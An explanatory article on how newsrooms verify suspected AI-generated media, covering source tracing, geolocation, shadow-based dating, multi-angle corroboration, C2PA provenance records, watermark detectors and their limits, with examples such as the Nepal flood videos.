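# How newsrooms verify suspected synthetic media, and where verification fails

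## What a newsroom must establish about a suspect recording

Synthetic media are pictures, video or sound generated or substantially altered with artificial intelligence (AI). A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Newsrooms have always had to check material their own staff did not record, and many of their methods predate generative AI. They look for the original, work out where and when it was recorded, and call people who would know. But AI can now produce a convincing recording of something that never happened, so journalists also have to ask whether there was an event to record at all.

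Suppose an unknown account sends an editor forty seconds of audio four days before an election. In it, a voice that sounds like a candidate's admits to taking money from a contractor. The editor does not know who sent it or who else has a copy, and she does not have a longer version. She can publish it, hold it while colleagues check it, drop it, or describe it in a report while stating that its authenticity is in doubt. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, expected such situations to slow honest reporting, because an outlet without a quick and reliable way to authenticate recordings may hold back evidence of a real and disturbing event for fear that it will turn out to be fake.

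Some cases are much easier to verify. In 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, someone altered a picture of Emma González, a student survivor, ripping up a shooting target so that she appeared to be ripping up the US Constitution. Many people believed the fakes, but Chesney and Citron say the damage was limited because the genuine picture was already in wide circulation and available at its source, journalists were paying close attention to the Parkland students, and the fakes were poor. The editor with the audio clip may have no original to compare it with, and she can't assume that a fake would be poorly made.

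### Authentication and verification

Her decision depends on whether someone generated or altered the recording, whether it shows what the people circulating it say it shows, and who supplied it and why. Journalists often call all of this fact-checking. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists organised by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) and New York University. It distinguishes between two parts of the work that this one term covers.

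Authentication means establishing that a recording is what its supplier says it is and that nobody generated or altered it. The report compares this to the rule in US federal courts that a party must support a finding that "the item is what the proponent claims it is". Verification means establishing that the claim people attach to the recording is true. The report's example is a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school. An investigator may show, with considerable effort, that the photograph is real and still not know whether the metal came from an Iranian missile or fell there on the day in question. New York Times journalists working on the picture asked experts about the fragment's origin, which no test for AI generation could have helped them determine.

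Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) makes the same point about photographs, which may carry accurate data on when and where they were taken and still not support the claims beside them. The candidate's audio could also be genuine and not support the claim about it, since she may have been repeating an accusation to deny it, or reading from a script. If someone pressed the record button a sentence late, the clip would pass every test for tampering because nothing in it was altered. In practice, checking whether a recording is genuine overlaps with checking the claim about it. A reporter who matches a video to a particular street has learned something about both whether the scene exists and whether the caption is right.

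A recording that fails authentication can also leave the underlying question open. In early July 2026, a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread widely on social media. Detection tools eventually caught it because it carried an invisible watermark, a hidden signal that some AI generators place in their output (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, 2026). Proving the photograph fake did not show that McConnell was well. A few days later, his office released an authentic photograph that it hoped would end the speculation about his health.

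Who supplied a recording affects how closely a newsroom should examine it, but doesn't establish whether it is authentic or whether its content is true, since a candidate's enemy may well hold a genuine tape. Chesney and Citron expect some people to use deepfakes to trap news organisations, as others have already tried with stings that involved no AI. Schellmann and colleagues judge current tools, to the extent that they work, better at checking content than at checking whether the person presenting it is who they claim to be. Workshop participants observed that a journalist often has no reliable way to confirm that a human being is on the other end of a video or phone call. This difficulty affects verification as a whole, because an editor who rings a witness or looks up an organisation's website now has to consider that someone may have fabricated the voice or the site.

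### The four outcomes

When a newsroom judges only whether a recording is synthetic, it can make two kinds of error. It can accept a synthetic recording as genuine, which is a false negative, or judge a genuine recording to be synthetic, which is a false positive.

A false negative harms the person the fake depicts, readers who act on it (by voting differently, for example), and the outlet, whose competitors will publicize the mistake. A false positive harms whoever made the recording, often at some risk, and anyone whose injury or mistreatment it documents. It also deprives readers of true information and benefits the person caught on the tape.

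Publishing a fake is probably a more visible error than rejecting a genuine recording. A newsroom that publishes a fake will usually hear about it, but a genuine recording that an editor wrongly rejects may never come up again. An editor who learns only from complaints will therefore grow more sceptical of recordings. With the same evidence, a stricter standard of proof lets fewer fakes through but rejects more genuine recordings. Reducing both errors together requires better evidence, and detection software, which makes both kinds of error, supplies only part of it.

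Verifying a recording correctly takes time, which can make the finding less useful. If a clip appears on the Thursday before a Sunday vote, confirming on Monday that it is genuine helps readers less than confirming it before they voted.

### The liar's dividend

Someone accused on the basis of a genuine recording can exploit the possibility of a false positive by claiming that the recording is fake. Chesney and Citron called the benefit of making this false claim the liar's dividend. They argue that the public has learned that forgers can produce convincing recordings, so listeners who cannot tell the difference by ear have as much reason to doubt an authentic recording as a forged one. The dividend therefore grows as campaigns to educate the public about deepfakes succeed.

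The article also describes a tactic in which the accused produces their own altered video or audio that appears to contradict the accusation. This is riskier than a bare denial because it can backfire badly if anyone has the skill to expose the forgery.

In 2019 this was a prediction. Chesney and Citron supported it by pointing to how successfully people had used "fake news" to dismiss damaging reports of all kinds, and to research showing that people tend to accept what suits their existing beliefs. They had no data on how audiences react when someone falsely calls a recording a deepfake. Experimenters have since tried to measure this. The argument about effort is easier to accept without an experiment. Schellmann and colleagues observe that faking is easy, checking is slow, and dismissing something true now takes almost no effort. A newsroom can have to spend days proving that a tape is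 real after a press office denies it in one sentence.

In the example, the candidate's denial is weak evidence either way, because an innocent candidate would say the clip was fake and so would many guilty ones. A denial is more useful when it comes with something a reporter can check, such as proof that the candidate was elsewhere at the time or a longer recording of the same conversation.

### Who does the checking

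A few large organisations employ visual investigation teams, which reconstruct events from footage, maps, satellite images and other publicly available material. The New York Times has one, and sometimes publishes an account of how it assessed an image. Fact-checking desks instead pick out claims that are already circulating and publish a finding on each. Some of these desks belong to news agencies. AFP, Germany's dpa, Austria's APA and Spain's EFE Verifica, for example, contributed to *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a monthly count by the fact-checking network of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). Others, such as the British charity Full Fact, are independent.

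Other newsrooms run news agencies' pictures and rely on their checks, and agencies have also begun to share their tools. NewscastStudio's *AP launches AP Verify to support digital content authentication in newsrooms* (2025) describes a browser-based platform that the Associated Press already used across its own newsrooms and was making available to other outlets. Its features include AI-assisted geolocation (using what is visible in a picture to work out where it was taken), object and landmark recognition, and transcription. These mostly help journalists verify what a recording shows, and a person still has to decide what the results mean.

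Small newsrooms commonly have neither a visual team nor a fact-checking desk. According to Schellmann and colleagues, mostly only the largest and best-funded organisations can afford the extra steps, expertise, databases and staff that verification requires. Reporters generally check their own work on breaking news. Fact-checkers, where an outlet employs them, are often junior or freelance, and editors can easily overrule them. This account draws on a one-day workshop, so it gives no figure for how many newsrooms are in that position, but it is plausible given the economics of local news. Schellmann and colleagues consider shared infrastructure, such as the pooled reporting that wire services once provided, underdeveloped. They name the investigative group Bellingcat and the Global Investigative Journalism Network among the models that others could scale up.

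### How much of the problem is synthetic

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reports that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked. Its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025, though it presents the comparison as anecdotal.

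Much of this material appears to do little harm. The October article is based on *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact with the University of Westminster. The study examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found that 94 created a substantively false or misleading understanding, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. Using a model for assessing the risk of harm, they rated 46 items (41%) as having substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, including violent unrest, financial scams and damage to health. The other 66 (59%) had very limited or no such potential.

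Those percentages need some care because the researchers describe their collection as a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample. The collection also includes false statements by chatbots as well as pictures and recordings, and the model rates potential for harm, not how many people were hurt. Still, the result is useful to an editor with limited staff, because a clip isn't worth a day's work just for being synthetic. The candidate's audio is worth that time because of what would happen if people believed it.

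Across Europe the share is lower. The 35 organisations in the European Union and Norway that contributed to EDMO's count published 1,525 fact-checking articles in September 2026, of which 235, or 15%, concerned content created or manipulated with AI. The share was higher in February, at about 17% (211 of 1,253 articles), but that was already three percentage points lower than in January (EDMO, 2026). Fact-checkers choose what to check, which may explain much of the gap between the British and European figures. They look for claims that seem false and are spreading, many of which consist only of words, so neither figure gives the chance that a clip in an editor's inbox is fake.

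Even so, about 85% of the European checks in September concerned falsehoods that did not involve AI, and old or miscaptioned footage remains a common way to mislead people about a war or a disaster. After the United States and Israel struck Iran at the end of February 2026, a flood of supposed war footage appeared online. *How the experts figure out what's real in the age of deepfakes* (Weatherbed, 2026), an article for The Verge, reports that it included old images, images of unrelated conflicts, and material made or manipulated with AI. A single story can involve both real and synthetic footage. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page lists a check on supposed footage of attacks on Riyadh airport, some of which was AI-generated and some of which was an old video of the airport in Dubai. A perfect detector of synthetic media would have flagged the generated footage but not the Dubai video,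 which was a genuine recording of a different airport.

Journalists do well to start by tracing a recording to its earliest copy and establishing where and when it was made, since an older upload or a fuller original can settle the question immediately. They can then look for a signed record of the file's origin and for watermarks. These checks are quick but often find nothing, because social media platforms regularly strip such data from posts. Next they examine the picture and sound for signs of generation and run detection tools, which Princeton CITP advises newsrooms to treat as components in a workflow, not as definitive classifiers of real and fake. If the question is still open and the stakes justify the delay, they call in outside analysts. The editor then decides whether to publish and how to describe any remaining doubt.

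## Tracing a recording to its source, place and time

A journalist who finds a newsworthy video should save it first, because the person who posted it may delete it. Poynter (2026), an American journalism institute, advises reporters to download the original file where they can, since a screen recording has poorer quality and lacks the original's metadata. Archive.today and the Wayback Machine can keep a dated copy of the post, including its caption and account name.

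In *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism*, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public-service broadcasters, also tells reporters to calculate a hash of the downloaded video. A hash is a string of characters computed from the file's contents, and any change to the file changes the string. A colleague can later repeat the calculation to confirm that the newsroom still has the file it downloaded. All this takes a few minutes. However, a matching hash doesn't show whether someone faked or altered the video before the newsroom saved it.

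### Finding the earliest copy

Large newsrooms describe the rest of the work in similar terms. Bellingcat's *A Beginner's Guide to Social Media Verification* (2021) tells readers to ask whether the content is the original, who posted it, where and when it was recorded, and why. The BBC asks where, when and why, according to GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos*. The New York Times first determines whether a video is "really new" and then examines it frame by frame, as Kaufman reported in *New York Times Takes Multiple Steps to Authenticate Videos* (2018).

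Fact-checkers usually look for an older copy with a reverse image search, using a service such as Google Lens or TinEye to find earlier appearances of a picture online. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) advised searching for stills from a video's opening or key moments, because no free service could search for a whole video at the time. Fact-checkers still use this method.

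Newsrooms traced many recordings after the floods in Nepal, which killed at least 616 people. Borkotoky (2026) reports in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* that a torrent of debris reached the valley floor at about half past eight on the morning of 26 August 2026, and that the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime. In *Fact-Check*, written for the Indian outlet The Quint, Anika K (2026) examined a video that joined two clips of destruction under a caption about Nepal. She searched for several stills from the first clip with Google Lens and found a Facebook post of 3 July 2021 about a landslide in Atami, Japan. An Australian broadcaster had shared the same footage that day, and Al Jazeera had reported the landslide. The second clip resembled an Instagram upload of 1 August 2025 from Tyrnyauz, Russia, where a mudslide had struck the day before.

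Anika K was less sure about the second location and wrote only that the clip "could be" from Russia. But a copy of the clip dates from 2025, so it can't show a flood in August 2026, wherever it was filmed.

The same reasoning works on staged or synthetic recordings. One widely shared video appeared to show the bodies of women killed by the floods. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to an Instagram post of 3 July 2026. That was before the Nepal disaster and also before the July floods in the Indian state of Assam, which earlier posts had claimed the video showed. The women were alive and acting. Borkotoky notes that the uploader had added a laughing emoji, and that no AI detector would have caught the video.

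Another clip showed an elephant pulling a drowning man to safety. Full Fact's *Clip of elephant rescuing man does not show this week’s flood* (2026) established that it had been online for weeks before the flood. According to Borkotoky, another group of fact-checkers checking the same clip noticed that no news outlet had reported such a rescue, then found a copy from 9 August, which disproved the caption. They ran a detection tool only after that, and it indicated that the clip was AI-generated. Under AFP's *How we work*, fact-checkers similarly cannot rely on a detection tool alone and must always carry out other checks, such as a reverse image search.

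A search takes "a matter of minutes", as Christiaan Triebert, then a trainer at Bellingcat, told Poynter. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because people who recycle footage sometimes mirror it, zoom in or turn it black and white to defeat the search engines. Bellingcat found footage of a 2011 attack on Moscow's Domodedovo airport circulating with fake timestamps as footage of the later airport attacks in Brussels and Istanbul. Such tricks don't always work. Nicholas reports in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, a check for the Australian Associated Press, that a Google search still led to the original Atami landslide clip after someone reversed it and posted it as footage of Nepal. The post drew more than 360,000 views.

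In a harder case, a video supposedly showed Ukrainian soldiers fighting near Svitlodarsk in December 2016. Bellingcat's searches returned copies from around that date, as they would have for a new recording, but the video showed a Russian night exercise from 2012. A soldier's laughter during the supposed battle was the clue, and a search for the Russian words for "training exercises" and "night" immediately found the original.

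Reverse searches almost always return nothing for breaking news video, according to Good Morning America's account of how ABC News checks footage. A video made an hour ago has no older copy, whether someone filmed it or generated it, so an empty result can't show whether it is genuine. The journalist has to look for other evidence.

### The uploader and the original file

The earliest copy at least gives the journalist an account to contact. The account's owner may not have filmed the recording, since people often send newsrooms pictures they have seen elsewhere, hoping to help. The Verification Handbook's *Verifying Images* points out that asking whether the picture is theirs can save a lot of time. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) advises reporters to learn what they can about an uploader before making contact, then challenge the person's story and compare it with other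 evidence.

Sometimes the account's other posts are enough to identify what a video shows. When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory shared a video of a container with chairs inside as evidence of child trafficking on board. Bellingcat looked up the TikTok username still visible on the video and found that the account's owner posted a lot of mining machinery. It then searched for "MineARC", the name on the container's door, and found a company that makes emergency refuge chambers for mines.

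Tracing the source can also support a recording's authenticity. Bellingcat traced an unsourced 2017 video of a military convoy in Lithuania to an upload from the previous day by a Major Anthony Clas. He had written about NATO activities for the US Army's website, so he was probably a communications officer and a credible source for the footage.

If the uploader filmed the event, the journalist should ask for the original file from the device and anything else the person recorded just before and after. A reply may take minutes or days, or never come. Bellingcat considers some videos nearly impossible to verify without the original. A longer recording may show how an incident began, and witnesses often have a second clip or a few bad photographs. A lack of extra footage or photographs proves little, because a frightened person may film for ten seconds and run. A forger could also generate extra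 shots, but each one would give the journalist more to compare with the real place.

The original file may also contain metadata, which is information the device saves about the recording, such as the time, camera model and coordinates. Reading it takes a few seconds and supplies a time and place to test, but a camera's clock may be wrong, and anyone with the right software can edit ordinary metadata. Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, warns that location tags can also be inaccurate because of device errors or editing. Missing metadata alone isn't suspicious, since social media platforms routinely remove it. The signed records that some cameras now produce are harder to alter.

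### Fixing the place

Geolocation can work without any metadata. In September 2016, police arrested a man suspected of bombings in New York and New Jersey in the town of Linden. Two photographs and a video from a passing driver soon appeared online. Bellingcat showed how a journalist could have checked them on the day:

1. One photograph showed part of an advertisement, with the digits 8211 and the word fragments "-ARS" and "-ODY", near a junction sign for Highway 619.
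2. A search for a Linden phone number containing 8211 produced Fernando's Auto Sales & Body Work, whose name fitted the fragments, and its address on East Elizabeth Avenue.
3. Google Street View showed the same scene as the photographs.
4. Twenty-six seconds into the video, the driver passed a sign for Bower Street, which crosses East Elizabeth Avenue close to the shop.

According to Bellingcat, this shouldn't take much longer than five minutes for someone who knows what to look for. Other footage contains far fewer clues. Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) concerns a video of women in niqabs that was captioned as showing London. The background contained little more than the end of a brick wall, some trees and blurry buildings, and the fact-checkers used AI to help them trace the video to Java. Bellingcat has tested 24 large language models on locating photographs. Google's AI Mode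 did best, but Poynter reports that the researchers still want a person to verify the models' suggestions.

A mismatch can expose synthetic footage as well as old footage. AI-generated images often contain illegible signs or the names of places that don't exist, so PolitiFact (2026) advises looking up visible street and shop signs on a map. A match is weaker evidence, because someone may have altered a genuine picture of the place, and its buildings would still match the map. The verification expert Henk van Ess describes "hybrid" images that are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform (Abu-Fadel, 2026, in *When seeing is no longer believing*).

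Geolocation can also go wrong because the reference images are out of date. When Higgins was locating a video connected with MH17, the airliner that a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014, he could not find the video's billboards in street images on Yandex Maps. Satellite images on Google Earth showed that the billboards were newer than the Yandex images. An investigator who relied on Yandex alone could have rejected the correct location.

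### Fixing the time

The EBU tells reporters to establish the place first, because most dating methods depend on it. A reporter can then compare buildings and vegetation in the video with a series of dated satellite pictures. If a roof is missing in one picture and present in the next, a video showing the roof half-built was filmed between those two dates. That range may be weeks or months long, depending on how often a satellite photographed the site.

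Shadows can narrow down the hour. If an upright object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *L* on level ground, the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is *h*/*L*. If a three-metre signpost casts a three-metre shadow, for example, the sun is at 45 degrees. The shadow also points directly away from the sun, which gives the sun's compass direction. The reporter enters the location and a proposed date into a calculator such as SunCalc and looks for a time when the sun was in that position.

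The EBU suggests that this may even give the exact date, which seems optimistic without other evidence. The sun follows almost the same path across the sky on two dates each year, so shadows from 26 August look much like those from about 17 April, and like those from the same dates in other years. In the signpost example, overestimating the shadow's length by 5% also lowers the sun's calculated elevation by about 1.4 degrees, which shifts the estimated time by at least five minutes, and by much more around midday. The method doesn't work on cloudy days. When there are shadows to measure, it is better at disproving a claimed time, for example when a video supposedly filmed at dawn contains short shadows.

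Weather records provide another quick test, though rain on the right day proves little in a wet month. A clock on a wall may be set to the wrong time. Matching the footage to a known event can be more informative. In April 2021, a Telegram channel shared a video of French police throwing down their handcuffs, supposedly in protest at Covid-19 lockdowns. Bellingcat searched for a description of the scene and found other videos of it from June 2020, along with a BBC article from the same week. The officers were protesting against a ban on chokeholds. Correcting the date alone would not have fixed the caption, which also gave the wrong reason for the protest.

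Because each method has gaps, the EBU wants reporters to confirm a date with at least two independent sources or methods. An easy case takes minutes, but Bellingcat says the most complex investigations, which are rare, can take months and still not give a definite answer.

### Footage from other angles

Finding no sign of tampering in a file shows only that any forger left no trace the analyst could detect, and this becomes weaker evidence as generators improve. Footage of the same moment from other people is harder to fake. When several people film a real event in a busy street, their videos agree without anyone arranging it. A fake compared with three strangers' videos would have to match the positions of the cars, the order of the sounds and the movements of everyone in view. A forger who made all four videos would also need accounts with no apparent connection to each other.

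After federal officers killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in early 2026, journalists at The Minnesota Star Tribune collected bystander videos of the shootings. They synchronised the videos by lining up the spikes that each gunshot produced in the audio. They could then follow events from several positions and contradict statements by members of the Trump administration. Storybench's *How an open-source investigation by the Wall Street Journal* describes how the Journal also compared several videos of the Pretti shooting and found that they appeared to contradict the official account.

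The Star Tribune's team thought they could follow the officer who shot Good by his haircut as he left the scene, but they lost sight of him for a few frames between clips, so they didn't report that he had left. Haley Willis of the New York Times described a similar standard in Gulf News' *This is how journalists figure out*: "we wait for multiple points of corroboration".

The lack of a second angle can be a warning sign. In March 2026, posts claimed that Iran had sunk the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. PolitiFact reasoned that people near such an attack would have seen it and might well have filmed it. This reasoning works well for an aircraft carrier or a city square, but poorly for a remote valley where only one person had a phone. When there are several angles, reporters also need to establish that they are independent, because ten accounts reposting one clip count as a single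 source, as do two generated clips from the same person.

Even several genuine videos may not answer an investigation's main question. After an explosion at the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, visual investigation teams analysed footage to find out who was responsible. Some of their findings contradicted each other, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*. Abu-Fadel reports that the Associated Press amended its investigation after new videos appeared, though it kept its broader assessment, and that CNN added an editor's note. The difficulty was in interpreting the footage, so better tests for synthetic media would not have removed it.

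Malachy Browne, who helps lead the New York Times team, has seen journalists in major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they did not fully understand this kind of analysis. In Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he recommends cross-checking with experienced colleagues and assuming nothing. He plots videos, photographs and people on a map and combines it with a chronology. The Times also publishes much of its reasoning, partly because people who hold more evidence may then come forward. The BBC gave a different reason for showing its reasoning when it launched its verification brand, BBC Verify, saying that audiences had asked to see how its journalists knew what they reported (BBC's *Explaining the 'how'*).

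### A missile fragment in a school courtyard

AFP distributed a picture of what appears to be the same missile remnant as the one in the photograph the New York Times checked in March 2026. The caption, which Channels TV reproduced, names the photographer as Maya Levin and places the object in a school courtyard in Peduel, an Israeli settlement in the occupied West Bank, on 23 March. If these are separate photographs of one object, they support each other. An editor could also ask Levin for the frames she took before and after, and compare the courtyard with satellite pictures of Peduel.

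Those checks would not rule out that someone had carried the metal in. Nor would they show who had fired the missile, so the Times turned to experts. Experts can identify a munition by comparing its shape and markings with pictures of known remnants, such as those in the archive of the Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP), but this does not establish where it fell. When the Times examined pictures of fragments from near a school in Minab, Iran, it found markings consistent with US military labelling but cautioned that it could not confirm where the fragments had come from on the ground (OSMP's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*). At Peduel, someone who saw or heard the missile land could help confirm that it fell there. The caption was plausible because Iran was firing barrages at Israel at the time, but a careful hoaxer would also write a plausible caption.

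### Why these checks are getting harder

Most of these methods compare a recording with something the journalist already trusts. Bellingcat identified the supposed trafficking container from a manufacturer's website, and the source of the Lithuanian video from articles on an army site. Schellmann and colleagues warn that AI can now produce a working website, a plausible domain history and false organisational records at very little cost. They argue that journalists never defined an authoritative source very precisely, and in practice relied on such sources being hard to fabricate. A forger could therefore supply both the recording and the documents that seem to confirm it. A reporter can look for copies of a website that an outside archive saved before the event, but that adds another check.

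Contacting the uploader has become less reassuring for the same reason. Schellmann and colleagues say the existing technical checks that a caller is human are not always feasible when a journalist is approaching a source, and they urge technologists to develop better ones. In the meantime, a reporter can call back on a number she has found independently, or ask about details of the street that aren't visible in the video. Sending a colleague to meet the source in person is a surer way to confirm that the source is human, but it doesn't show that the source filmed the video.

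Reference material is also disappearing. Alison Killing of the Financial Times says far less open-source footage has come out of Iran and Gaza than out of Syria and Ukraine, according to Abu-Fadel. Planet Labs, a satellite company, stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. Months later, Google briefly added a feature to Google Earth that could generate fake satellite views, and withdrew it after criticism. Reporters often can't visit the site instead. AFP could not reach Minab, for example, and foreign media need explicit approval from the Iranian authorities to report there (AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026)).

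Higgins told The Verge that Bellingcat's methods still hold because they focus on provenance and context, "not just pixels". The Nepal checks support him, at least for recycled footage and for events that many people filmed. His argument is weaker for a newly generated clip from a place with few witnesses and no recent satellite images, because there is little context to check. It is weaker still for audio, since the editor with forty seconds of a candidate's voice has no street to locate or shadow to measure, and may depend on finding the person who recorded it or someone else who was in the room. Browne expects audio verification in particular to become extremely difficult.

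According to Abu-Fadel, Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, says open-source investigators once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now need expensive software. Browne expects shrinking budgets to be a major challenge, especially outside large newsrooms. Even the BBC recently closed its social media investigations unit.

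## Checking signed provenance records and watermarks

A provenance record is data attached to a file that states how someone made and edited the file. Unlike ordinary metadata, it carries a digital signature that should expose any later change. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose supporters include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and several news organisations. Software often displays C2PA records to the public as "Content Credentials". Watermarks do a related job, but their signal is in the picture or sound itself.

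### How a signed record works

A camera that supports the C2PA standard can attach a signed record to a picture when it takes it. Leica's M11-P became the first such consumer camera in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions, which include details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash of the image data. It lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim with a private key (a secret number that only the signer should hold) and embeds the whole package, called a manifest, in the image file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to produce a new one.

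A certificate links the public key to its owner. C2PA (2025) compares this to the system web browsers use for secure sites, in which recognised authorities issue the certificates. C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. A camera with an internet connection can obtain a timestamp from an outside service, which shows that the picture and its manifest existed by that time. If nobody has added a timestamp by the time the certificate expires, the record stops validating.

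The photographer next crops the picture in editing software that supports the standard. Cropping changes the image data, so the camera's hash will no longer match. The software therefore checks the camera's manifest against the original picture before the edit and records the result. It then writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the edits, signs it with its own key, and keeps the camera's manifest alongside it. If a picture editor makes further changes, their software adds another manifest in the same way.

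A newsroom that receives the finished file can't repeat the first check, because the file no longer contains the uncropped image. The newsroom has to trust that the software did the check properly. C2PA also acknowledges that the history can have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, whoever signs the next manifest implicitly vouches for the crop.

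To check the record, a journalist opens the file in a validator. This tool recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the public key, and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. It then displays the history that the signers recorded.

### What a valid signature proves

If all of this works, the journalist learns that nobody has altered the record or the protected parts of the file since the last signature, and that the signer held a recognised certificate. This doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a screen showing a synthetic picture would also produce a valid record of a photograph. The signature also doesn't show that the caption is accurate. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

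Even the narrower guarantee has failed in tests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of the standard, describes how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe validator still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The researchers also changed the location in a signed photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The standard allows devices to leave location data unprotected so that people can remove it for privacy.

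Genuine records can also fail validation. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses, including journalism.

Their warning is a persuasive argument against publishing a picture on the strength of a valid signature alone, but a less persuasive one for ignoring the records. A valid record names a device or program, and often a time, so a reporter has specific claims to ask the photographer about and check against the scene. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, accept part of the criticism. They say that records from a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to protect the signing process in secure hardware. Certificates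 under newer versions of the standard state how secure the signing device is. Validators don't yet display this consistently, so a newsroom with an important picture would benefit from using more than one.

### Watermarks and the tools that read them

A generator adds an invisible watermark by slightly changing a picture's pixels or a recording's sound in a pattern that people can't see or hear. A matching detector looks for that pattern. A watermark usually carries much less information than a manifest, perhaps only an identifying number, but it can survive a screenshot, which creates a new file without the manifest.

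Some systems combine signed provenance records with watermarks. The watermark contains a number that links to an online copy of the full record, so a checker can recover it after someone has stripped the record from the file.

Google's AI products embed a watermark called SynthID in pictures, audio and video. Google gave journalists and other early testers a detector in 2025, then added detection to its Gemini chatbot, Chrome and Google Search in late 2025 and 2026. EBU Spotlight (2026), from a fact-checking network of European broadcasters, notes that anyone can now upload a file to Gemini and ask whether AI made it. Fact-checkers can also use a separate dashboard.

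OpenAI has attached C2PA records to generated images since 2024. In May 2026 it also adopted the SynthID watermark for images and released a public tool that checks for both signals (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It extended the watermark and the tool to audio at the end of July. Newsrooms can apply for higher limits on the version that connects to their own software. OpenAI says audio clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally give the best results, so the editor with forty seconds of a candidate's voice has a suitable file. A match would be an important finding, but without one the clip could still have come from another company's voice generator, or from OpenAI's before it added the watermark.

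Other companies have their own detectors, and each works mainly on material from that company's products:

| Detector | Files the public can check | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Gemini | Images, audio and video | SynthID; Gemini also reads C2PA records |
| OpenAI | Images, audio and PDFs, but not video | SynthID and C2PA records from OpenAI |
| Meta | Images, audio and video | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal |
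| TikTok | Images and video | C2PA records and invisible watermarks |

A journalist who doesn't know which generator produced a file may have to try every company's detector, and many companies don't offer one. Rules that took effect in California and the European Union on 2 August 2026 require at least some AI companies to provide public detectors. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an investigation with the human rights group WITNESS, looked at 13 companies that month and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

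Coverage can also vary within a single company. The French company Mistral announced in December 2026 that it had added watermarks and C2PA records. By default, they are on in its Vibe app but off for developers who use its models through Studio or the API, which connects the models to the developers' own software (Williams, 2026, *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*).

### What a hit and a miss mean

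A detected watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool processed a file, because a file that never went through one is very unlikely to contain the pattern by chance. But OpenAI's help page gives no false-positive rate for pictures or sound, so outsiders can't say exactly how unlikely this is. A trusted manifest from an AI company is also strong evidence.

A missing watermark or provenance record proves almost nothing about whether a file is synthetic. A synthetic file may lack them because its generator never added them, because a platform or an ordinary edit destroyed them, or because someone removed them deliberately. Genuine recordings usually have no provenance record either, since many cameras and phones don't create one. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that they should assume nothing from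 the absence alone.

An editor can learn little when a tool finds no watermark. Suppose a newsroom checks 100 pictures, of which 50 are synthetic, and 20 of those 50 carry a watermark that the tool can read. The tool flags those 20, leaving 80 pictures, of which 30 are synthetic. Finding no watermark has therefore lowered the chance that a picture is synthetic from 50% to about 38%. The real share of synthetic pictures with readable watermarks is unknown, and it is probably lower for those made by people who intend to deceive, because they can choose a generator that doesn't add a readable watermark.

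A file's signed provenance record and its watermark check can also disagree. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, includes a sample result in which the tool found a trusted C2PA record from OpenAI but no SynthID watermark. The record still shows AI involvement, even without a detected watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a watermark that contradicts the signed history gives a reviewer a specific reason to investigate.

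Even a correct detection doesn't show that the event was invented. OpenAI warns that its signals can't be used to tell whether a tool generated the whole file or edited an uploaded one. A flagged image may be a genuine photograph that someone sharpened with AI. Young and colleagues also describe attacks that make authentic media appear synthetic, which would help someone trying to dismiss real evidence.

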